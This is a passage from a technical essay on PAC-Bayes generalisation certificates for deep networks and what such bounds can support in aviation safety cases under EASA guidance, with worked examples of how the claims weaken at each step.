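$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \ln\frac{1}{P(A)}.$$

A bigger region has a smaller KL divergence, and if the networks in it also fit the training data, the bound on their average risk is low. The Gaussian posteriors in the experiments are not restricted priors, but the formula gives a sense of scale. A KL divergence of 5144 corresponds to a region with a prior probability of about $10^{-2234}$, which is large only compared with alternatives such as the network trained on random labels, at about $10^{-87{,}350}$.

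### What the random labels add

In the random-label experiment, Dziugaite and Roy trained the T-600 architecture on images labelled by coin toss. Training took 120 passes through the data instead of 20, but the network reached a training error of 0.7%, so the architecture can memorise random labels. Minimising the bound then produced a posterior with a KL divergence of 201,131 and a training error of 11.2%. They report the bound as 1.352, using the square-root shortcut. Inverting the binary KL gives about 0.99, which is still useless because guessing is wrong only half the time.

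Some of this contrast was unavoidable, because every classifier has a risk of exactly 50% on random labels. The binary KL divergence between the training error of 0.112 and 0.5 is 0.34. With 55,000 examples, by the theorem, any posterior with that training error must have a KL divergence of at least about 18,800, barring an unlucky sample. The other 180,000 or so is hard to interpret. Dziugaite and Roy remark that the training error should ideally have risen to nearly 50% while the KL divergence fell to almost zero, so the reported figure partly reflects where the optimiser stopped.

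I would put more weight on the true-label result, because no theorem required it.

PAC-Bayes theory does not imply that a network with 471,000 weights, fitted to real digits, must have a region nearby with a KL divergence as low as 5144. The finding also held as the networks grew from 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, with certificates staying between 16.1% and 22.3%.

With true labels, the original network was always closer to the posterior mean than random draws from the posterior were. This is further evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds, because draws in high dimensions almost never land near the mean. Being closer than the draws amounts to minimising the bound having moved the weights by less than about one posterior standard deviation each, in root mean square. The weights moved much further with random labels.

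### Where the explanation falls short

The region contains the ordinary network, but the certificate covers only the average over the region, as Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) require a successful bound to apply to the unmodified trained network. All the small bounds they knew of for deep networks failed this condition because they covered compressed, stochastic or further optimised networks.

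A second worry is that the search may have partly created the good region it found. After ordinary training, Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 more optimisation steps on an objective that rewards wide noise and closeness to the initial weights, neither of which ordinary training rewards directly. They let the mean move because they could not get such tight bounds otherwise. It moved only a little, which limits this worry but does not remove it. A good control would start the same search from networks that fit the true labels but generalise badly. If the search found equally good regions around those networks, the existence of such a region would not explain why ordinarily trained networks generalise better.

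The certificate's error bound is also several times the true error. It would be just as valid for a network that gets 16% of new images wrong, so it can help explain why T-600 beats guessing but not why its test error is 1.8%. Dziugaite and Roy concede that they cannot entirely explain the magnitude of generalisation.

Nagarajan and Kolter add that a bound should shrink with more data as fast as the error does. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST and found that the test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while the distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The KL divergence contains the square of that distance, so if the prior's width stays fixed, that part of $\mathrm{KL}/n$ falls no faster than $n^{-0.2}$. Ten times as much data would then cut the error by 63% but this part of the bound by at most 37%. An optimised posterior might do better, since its mean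 can move back towards the initial weights.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter's best-known objection is to carrying a bound back to the original network. Most proofs that attempt this use *uniform convergence*, showing that training error and risk are close for every network in some class at once. Shrinking the class can tighten the bound. Nagarajan and Kolter shrink it as far as possible, to the classifiers that the training algorithm produces on typical datasets, and construct a case where the bound is still useless.

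Each input in their linear example has a few coordinates that carry the label and a large number, $D$, that contain only Gaussian noise. The classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds a copy of every training example's noise to its weights. The table shows the resulting scores when $D$ is 1,000 times the number of training examples. A positive total means a correct answer.

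| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier misclassifies about 0.004% of new examples, but it misclassifies every training example when the example's noise is reversed. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric, the reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small share of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier has its own bad dataset. Some classifier with almost no risk therefore still has 100% error on a dataset that wasn't excluded, so the uniform bound is close to 1.

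Nagarajan and Kolter extend the argument to two standard ways of derandomising a PAC-Bayes bound. The additive method adds the change in error that the noise causes on training and new data, and the other method uses a margin argument. They prove that the additive method cannot give a bound below about 0.22 in the linear example, however small the true gap is. Such a bound is too loose to be useful for a classifier that almost never errs, though it is not strictly vacuous. The margin method has a similar lower limit.

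A certificate for a random network can be valid without explaining why the ordinary network generalises. For example, deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves a smaller classifier with low risk and a good bound. But that bound does not explain why the original classifier also works, and in this example no two-sided uniform convergence argument can extend it to the original. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that real networks similarly combine a simple overall fit with many microscopic fluctuations, and that adding noise or compressing the network may suppress the fluctuations.

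They have some experimental support. They trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 1,000 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error was low and fell with more training data. Yet when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every moved point.

The result covers only training without explicit regularisation and only two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the test error. In the linear example, the classifier's error on the reversed data is higher than its true error, and overestimating the error is harmless. A one-sided bound might avoid the problem, although Nagarajan and Kolter see no easy way to prove one with existing tools.

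### The surrogate reply

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept the counterexample but not the pessimism. They propose bounding a surrogate $Q$ and accounting for its difference from the learned network $h$ separately:

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) = \big[R(h) - R(Q)\big] + \big[R(Q) - \hat R(Q)\big] + \big[\hat R(Q) - \hat R(h)\big].$$

They state it for averages over training sets, but the algebra holds for a single one. The published error rates for T-600 show what each term contributes, with the random network as the surrogate:

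| Term | Measured value (percentage points) | What limits it without test data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the ordinary network minus risk of the random one | −1.6 | nothing known |
| Risk of the random network minus its training error | 0.6 | the certificate, at 13.3 |
| Training error of the random network minus that of the ordinary one | 2.7 | direct measurement |
| Total | 1.7 | |

If someone could prove that the risk difference in the top row is never positive, 16.1% would also be a valid bound on the ordinary network's risk. The difference can be no larger than the rate at which the stochastic and ordinary networks disagree, but measuring that rate takes fresh inputs, which the learner didn't have.

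Negrea and colleagues show that the method can succeed where direct uniform convergence fails. In one example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier errs only on a new string that is a training string with every bit flipped. Flipping every bit in the training set gives an equally probable dataset on which this classifier is nearly always wrong. Their surrogate replaces the first $k$ bits of each training string with new random bits for every prediction. The surrogate has the same risk on average, but it is almost always right on the flipped strings. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, replacing 20 bits gives a bound of about 1.4% on the expected gap between the original classifier's risk and training error. Replacing 30 bits gives about 0.001%.

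A badly chosen surrogate makes the decomposition a tautology. If $Q$ is the learned network itself, the middle term is the whole original gap. If $Q$ ignores the training set, the middle term averages zero, but the original gap reappears in the other two terms. Negrea and colleagues could find a useful surrogate in the bit-string example because they knew exactly how the data and the classifier worked. They had the same knowledge in their other example, linear regression, where the surrogate is the model fitted to noise-free labels. The reply therefore shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation, but it does not supply the missing part for a network trained on real images.

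### Recent tests of the flat-region idea

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test the hypothesis more directly by measuring regions instead of bounding their average risk. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimated the volume of the region around a trained network by moving in 500 random directions until the training loss passed a threshold. In an experiment close to the control described above, they also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with extra, wrongly labelled images, so that the networks fitted the correct data but generalised badly. The regions around these networks were nearly always smaller than those around normal ones, as the flat-region explanation predicts.

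Fan and colleagues' other main result goes against this explanation. Networks trained on much more data generalised far better, but their regions, when measured using only a small part of the data, were smaller than those of networks trained on that small part alone. Gradient descent does seem to favour large regions, but a larger region does not always mean a lower risk.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a PAC-Bayes bound that is lower for flatter minima and concludes that flatter minima generalise better. This conclusion does not follow, because an upper bound on the risk can fall while the risk itself rises. Flatness is also hard to define, because many measures of it change when one rescales the layers of a ReLU network without altering its output. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) notes that some flatness-based bounds are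 sensitive to such rescaling.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, asked whether volume alone would be enough. They used networks whose weights can only be $+1$ or $-1$, so that volume is simply a count, and estimated how accurate a typical network with no training errors is. For their base model on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

| Training images | Typical network with no training errors | Full-batch gradient descent | Mini-batch gradient descent |
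|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues emphasise that the advantage of gradient descent shrinks as the data grow, from 30.2 to 13.5 points for the full-batch version. However, that advantage grows from 1.7 to 2.2 when measured as a ratio of error rates, while the ratio for the mini-batch version falls from 1.6 to 1.4. Volume therefore accounts for much of the accuracy at 600 images, but the training method still matters. It is unknown whether this holds for ordinary weights and 55,000 images.

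They also doubt that volume is a fundamental explanation, calling it "either tautological or ill-defined", because which networks generalise depends on data outside the training set. They prefer to start from *simplicity bias*, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. If real digits follow a fairly simple rule, networks that capture it take up a relatively large share of the prior, so the KL divergence is low. The certificate measures how large that share is, but explaining why it is that large requires a theory of the architecture and the data.

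## What can a safety case claim from such a certificate?

In a safety case, a PAC-Bayes certificate can support only the claim that the random network's average error rate is below a stated limit on data like the training data. Claims about the deployed network, its operating conditions or the harm its errors could do need other evidence. The certificate is also far too weak to support claims about rare failures.

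A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this landing aid does not cause accidents more often than the rules allow", and breaks it into smaller claims until a test, proof or analysis can support each one.

In PAC-Bayes theory, a certificate is a computed number. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) uses the usual engineering definition of certification, in which a third party gives written assurance that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. A network can therefore have a PAC-Bayes certificate without being certified in the engineering sense.

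### What European aviation guidance asks for

Aviation is a good test case because its European regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), explicitly asks for generalisation bounds. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, sets objectives for machine learning systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."

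EASA defines the generalisation gap $G$ of a trained model $f$ as the difference between its error in operation and its error on the training data $D$. A bound then has the form

$$\Pr\big[G(f, D) < \varepsilon\big] > 1 - \delta,$$

where the probability is over possible training sets, as in PAC-Bayes theory. But $f$ here is the trained model itself, so a certificate for the random network doesn't have this form without a further argument.

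An applicant could try to install the random network instead, but EASA describes implementation as beginning with freezing the model, for example by turning its weights into constants. A random network would also have to store standard deviations and generate random numbers on board. EASA already expects to need special guidance for graphics processors, partly because their timing can be non-deterministic.

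As an example of a bound, EASA gives one based on the VC dimension $d$, a classical measure of how complex a family of models is:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Even for $d = 1{,}000$, which is tiny for deep learning, limiting the gap to one percentage point with 99% confidence would require about 124 million training examples. EASA comments that bounds for large models are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". It does not rule out applicants relying on sharper bounds in future. For now, it points them to held-out bounds, which come from the testing phase and don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large test set.

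EASA based this judgement on a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control software. The study appeared in March 2020, before Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published their certificate of 1.55%. PAC-Bayes certificates could plausibly provide the sharper bounds EASA has in mind, but the tightest ones were obtained on datasets of small images and usually apply to stochastic networks.

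Other objectives limit how an applicant can use a bound. The data must be representative (DM-07), and the applicant must check the expected bounds against test data (LM-14). If the team changes the model or its data because of poor test results, it may need a new test set. LM-04 applies again when someone moves an approved function to another airport, because the inputs may differ there.

### The 2026 draft

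EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with a remote human or none (EASA, 2026). The consultation ran until 12 August.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the draft splits LM-04 into an "a priori" objective, S-LM-06, and an "a posteriori" objective, SU-LM-14. SU-LM-14 also takes over the old requirement to check the bounds on test data. Christensen and colleagues expect statistical bounds to remain too loose for S-LM-06 when the network is large. A PAC-Bayes certificate would presumably count towards S-LM-06, since it comes from training data, while a held-out bound would count towards SU-LM-14.

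None of this is binding yet. In a paper for a regulators' conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 as proposed and as a step towards future rulemaking. The formal process began in November 2025 with a notice that EASA describes as proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026). Ryan (2026) also reported a move towards domain-specific requirements in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, published in September 2026.

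Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) cover the step from a trained model to an installed one in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the second joint study by EASA and Daedalean. They say performance guarantees must still hold on the operational platform, and call this a fundamental requirement. They also say that any guarantee on unseen data requires inputs from the right distribution.

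The study carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectations about future certification or approval, so nobody can cite it as official acceptance of a statistical bound for either a random or a fixed network. The concept papers likewise describe evidence an applicant might offer and do not approve any particular system.

Methods for meeting the objectives are still under development. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification method for machine-learning software existed at the time. EASA has since sponsored a research project, MLEAP, and EASA's slides list one of its tasks under the heading "Generalization guarantee". In the project's report, EASA notes that several areas need further research to find practical ways of showing compliance.

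### From the random network to an installed one

In the MNIST experiment by Bazinet and colleagues, the stochastic network errs on at most 2.28% of inputs, with 99% confidence. Suppose an airline wants to install the deterministic network from the same experiment in a device that reads handwritten fuel figures from paper forms. The hazard is that the device overstates the fuel on board.

| What the claim is about | Error at most | Evidence for this step | Does a PAC-Bayes theorem supply it? |
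|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, MNIST digits | 2.28% | Certificate | Yes |
| Fixed network, MNIST digits | 4.83% | Disagreements on fresh images | No |
| Installed program, MNIST digits | 4.87% | Comparison of the two versions' outputs | No |
| Installed program, digits on real forms | 9.6% | Study of the airline's forms | No |
| Installed program, whole four-digit figures | 38.5% | Adding up the errors for each digit | Only if the certificate used this loss |

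The fixed network has different weights from any network the posterior is likely to produce. Accounting for this difference by counting disagreements on 10,800 fresh images raises the bound to 4.83%, still with 99% confidence.

The device may store weights with fewer bits, use another mathematical library or run code that a compiler has rearranged. Any of these can change the predicted label when the top two scores are nearly tied. EASA therefore wants applicants to assess the effect of quantisation (LM-06), check that conversion has not harmed the model's properties (IMP-06) and repeat the test-set evaluation on the converted model (IMP-08). It also wants them to test the model on the target platform and with the sensors it will use (IMP-11).

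If the airline runs the original and installed versions on the same 10,800 images and gets identical labels, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the two versions disagree on at most 0.043% of inputs. Adding this term raises the bound to 4.87%. The airline could avoid the term by using the installed version in the first disagreement count.

**Input distribution.** American census workers and high-school students wrote the MNIST digits, and ground crews may write differently. Suppose the airline can show that at least 95% of the digits on its forms follow the MNIST distribution, while the rest are smudged or otherwise unlike the original data. In the worst case, the device misreads all of that 5%, so its error rate could be

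$$0.95 \times 4.87\% + 5\% \approx 9.6\%.$$

In practice, establishing the 5% figure could be harder than computing the certificate.

The theorem also assumes independent examples, and EASA includes independent sampling in its definition of representative data. Consecutive frames of a landing video are nearly identical, so 55,000 frames from a hundred landings contain far less information than 55,000 independent images. The theorem therefore would not guarantee a bound computed with $n = 55{,}000$.

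The certificate covers misread digits, but the hazard is a wrong fuel figure. A four-digit figure is wrong if any of its digits is wrong, so up to 38.5% of figures could be wrong. Misreading the last digit changes the figure very little, but reading a leading 1 as a 7 could be fatal. If 10% of digits are 1s, an overall error rate of 4.87% could mean that 48.7% of the 1s are misread.

PAC-Bayes bounds work for any loss between 0 and 1, so the developers could choose a loss that is 1 only when the device substantially overstates the fuel. They would then need a dataset of complete forms, and $n$ would be the number of forms instead of the number of digits.

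The probability that at least one step of the argument fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, even if the steps are not independent. The certificate and the disagreement count together have 99% confidence. Adding the software comparison reduces this to 98%, and adding the study of the forms, if it also has 99% confidence, reduces it to 97%. If an aircraft had twenty components, each with an argument like this one at 97% confidence, the confidence that all twenty bounds hold could be as low as 40%.

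A team can avoid this at little cost by dividing a total failure probability among the steps in advance.

### The limit on rare failures

Even a perfect record gives only a modest guarantee. Suppose the random network makes no errors on 55,000 examples and the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero. When the training error is zero, the binary KL divergence is $-\ln(1 - R(Q))$, which is almost the same as $R(Q)$ for small risks. With 99% confidence, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is then

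$$R(Q) \lesssim \frac{\ln(2\sqrt{55{,}000}/0.01)}{55{,}000} \approx \frac{10.76}{55{,}000} \approx 0.0002,$$

or about 2 errors in 10,000 inputs. A component that makes one decision per second could make an error every hour and a half without violating this bound. By contrast, the customary target for catastrophic failures in large aircraft is fewer than one per billion flight hours.

More data lowers the limit, but only roughly in proportion to the number of examples:

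| Examples, all without error | PAC-Bayes-kl bound with zero KL (errors per million) | Held-out bound (errors per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8,700 | 4,600 |
| 55,000 | 196 | 84 |
| 1 million | 12 | 4.6 |
| 1 billion | 0.016 | 0.0046 |

Certifying at most one error per billion decisions with the PAC-Bayes-kl bound would require about 17 billion independent examples without an error. Testing on held-out data has the same basic problem, since the held-out bound would still require 4.6 billion.

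Real certificates are weaker still, because a KL divergence of zero would mean that the network learned nothing from the examples used in the bound. With the T-600 network's KL divergence of 5144, the bound would be about 9% even if the random network had made no training errors. The correction for sampling the weights also allows an error rate of about 0.26% on its own, even if none of 2,000 sampled networks makes an error.

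A single component does not have to meet the target for the whole aircraft, because a pilot or a second system may catch its mistakes. If two detectors each failed on 2 in 10,000 inputs and their failures were independent, both would fail together on only 4 in 100 million. But fog can impair two cameras at once, and separate certificates for the two detectors do not bound how often their failures coincide. One could certify the joint failure rate directly, but the same amount of data could not establish a bound below about 2 in 10,000.

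### Particular inputs, attackers and new conditions

An average error rate does not show which inputs the network gets wrong. A stochastic network with a Gibbs risk of 2% might have a 2% chance of error on every input, or it might always fail on 2% of inputs and never on the rest. In the second case, the network could be useless in a particular kind of weather and still satisfy its certificate.

Suppose fog makes up 2% of the training images and a detector fails on all of them and no others. If the airline then flies a route where half the images contain fog, the error rate rises from 2% to 50%. The certificate remains correct for the original mixture of conditions. To make a claim about fog, the developers would need a bound computed from fog images alone, so $n$ would be smaller.

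Averages are even less informative when someone may attack the network. An image can be so rare that it would never appear among a billion ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows how to construct it can present it on purpose. Only a bound on a loss that accounts for such attacks, like the one by Mustafa and colleagues, addresses this threat, and it covers only the kinds of change that the loss allows for.

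EASA treats these issues separately from generalisation. It asks applicants to show that the model's output is stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, over the whole range of operating conditions (LM-12). It also asks them to test the model in adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the expected distribution and on adversarial cases (LM-13). Cima and colleagues discuss runtime monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs. A monitor can make the assumption about the input distribution more credible, but the safety case must include the monitor's own error rate.

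### The case for testing the installed system

A direct test can replace most of the chain. The fixed MNIST network had a test error of 0.5%, so it would misread about 2% of four-digit figures if real forms were no harder than the test images. Suppose the airline runs 300 independently sampled real forms, with one figure each, through the installed device and finds six wrong figures. The held-out bound on the rate of wrong figures is then about 4.8% with 99% confidence, compared with 38.5% at 97% confidence for the worked argument.

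The test covers the fixed weights, compiled code, actual handwriting and whole figures together. It relies on future forms resembling the sample, and it cannot establish very low error rates. But if an applicant can get a few hundred labelled examples from real operation, I think the main numerical claim should rest on them rather than on the certificate.

### Formal verification

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to show that a network has some property for every input in a region, including rare inputs and those from a malicious source. No average can support this kind of claim. Christensen and colleagues describe how an early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of neural networks for collision avoidance. But its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and a later comparison found no tool that was both complete and scalable.

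EASA says formal methods are promising for showing robustness but appear limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around particular inputs. Formal methods also need a precise specification. Engineers can specify that a system must not advise a left turn when an intruder is close on the left, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show an aircraft.

### Safety Nets and exhaustive checks

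If the inputs form a finite list, developers can check them all. Christensen and colleagues did this for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems that advise pilots to turn or change altitude to avoid a collision. Both systems take their advice from large tables, and a neural network can store most of a table in much less memory.

A *Safety Net* corrects the network's errors. The developers train the network on the whole table, run it on every entry and save the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. In operation, the system first checks these exceptions for the current situation and uses the network only if it finds no match.

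| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (altitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and exceptions | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The VCAS networks are wrong on 2.23% of entries, close to the 2.28% in the MNIST certificate. But a certificate would only have bounded the error rate, whereas the exhaustive check found all of the roughly 810,000 errors and the exceptions corrected them. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap is zero by construction, which would satisfy LM-04 and SU-LM-14 without any statistics.

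That is true for the entries in the table. Real altitudes and speeds vary continuously, and the system rounds them to the nearest entry. Far from the other aircraft, neighbouring entries in VCAS are 1,000 feet apart in relative altitude, so the guarantee doesn't show that the advice is right between them. An earlier Safety Net had a proof for continuous regions, but only for a restricted set of speeds and times. The check also treats the original table as correct, so it cannot reveal bad advice in the table.

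Scale is another limit. HCAS holds both aircraft at a single speed, and each of its networks covers 53,792 entries. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion entries in each part. That might still be feasible, but a table of all possible camera images would not be. Even at the size of an MNIST image, with 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about $10^{1888}$ possible images.

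### When a certificate adds something

For a vision system, there is no complete list to check and often no specification to prove, so the evidence has to be partly statistical. A certificate is most useful there when labelled examples are very scarce, for instance when each one requires a flight test. It also suits systems that run the random predictor itself, such as a robot that draws a new policy for each task.

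Developers can also check a certificate against a later test. If the 2.28% certificate is correct, the random network should make at most about 228 errors on 10,000 new test images. If it made 300, nearly five standard deviations more, the developers would have good reason to suspect dependent examples, a mismatch between the datasets or a programming error. EASA invites this kind of comparison by pairing LM-04 with LM-14. However, if the training and test data come from the same collection, both can miss the same operating conditions, and agreement between the certificate and the test result is no evidence about those conditions.

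None of these uses makes the certificate sufficient on its own. EASA's objectives on robustness, data and implementation would apply even if the bound were much tighter.

### Wordings that the evidence supports

A defensible claim specifies the predictor, the source of the inputs, the kind of error and the confidence level. The examples below use the figures from the worked argument and the zero-error calculation.

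| Justified | Overclaims |
|---|---|
| "With 99% confidence, a network that draws fresh weights for each input mislabels at most 2.28% of digits from the source of the training data." | "The installed network has a certified error rate of at most 2.28%." |
| "With 98% confidence, the installed program mislabels at most 4.87% of digits from that source." | "The device misreads at most 4.87% of fuel figures." |
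| "The bound is an average over the conditions in the training data." | "The bound holds in every condition in the training data." |
| "The random network made no errors on 55,000 examples, and its error rate is at most 2 in 10,000 with 99% confidence." | "Dangerous errors are practically impossible." |
| "The system gives the same advice as the original table at every entry." | "The system always gives safe advice." |
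| "We offer this bound as evidence towards objective LM-04." | "The network is certified for use in aircraft." |

Nor should an applicant present 99% confidence as the chance that a particular answer is right or that the aircraft is safe.
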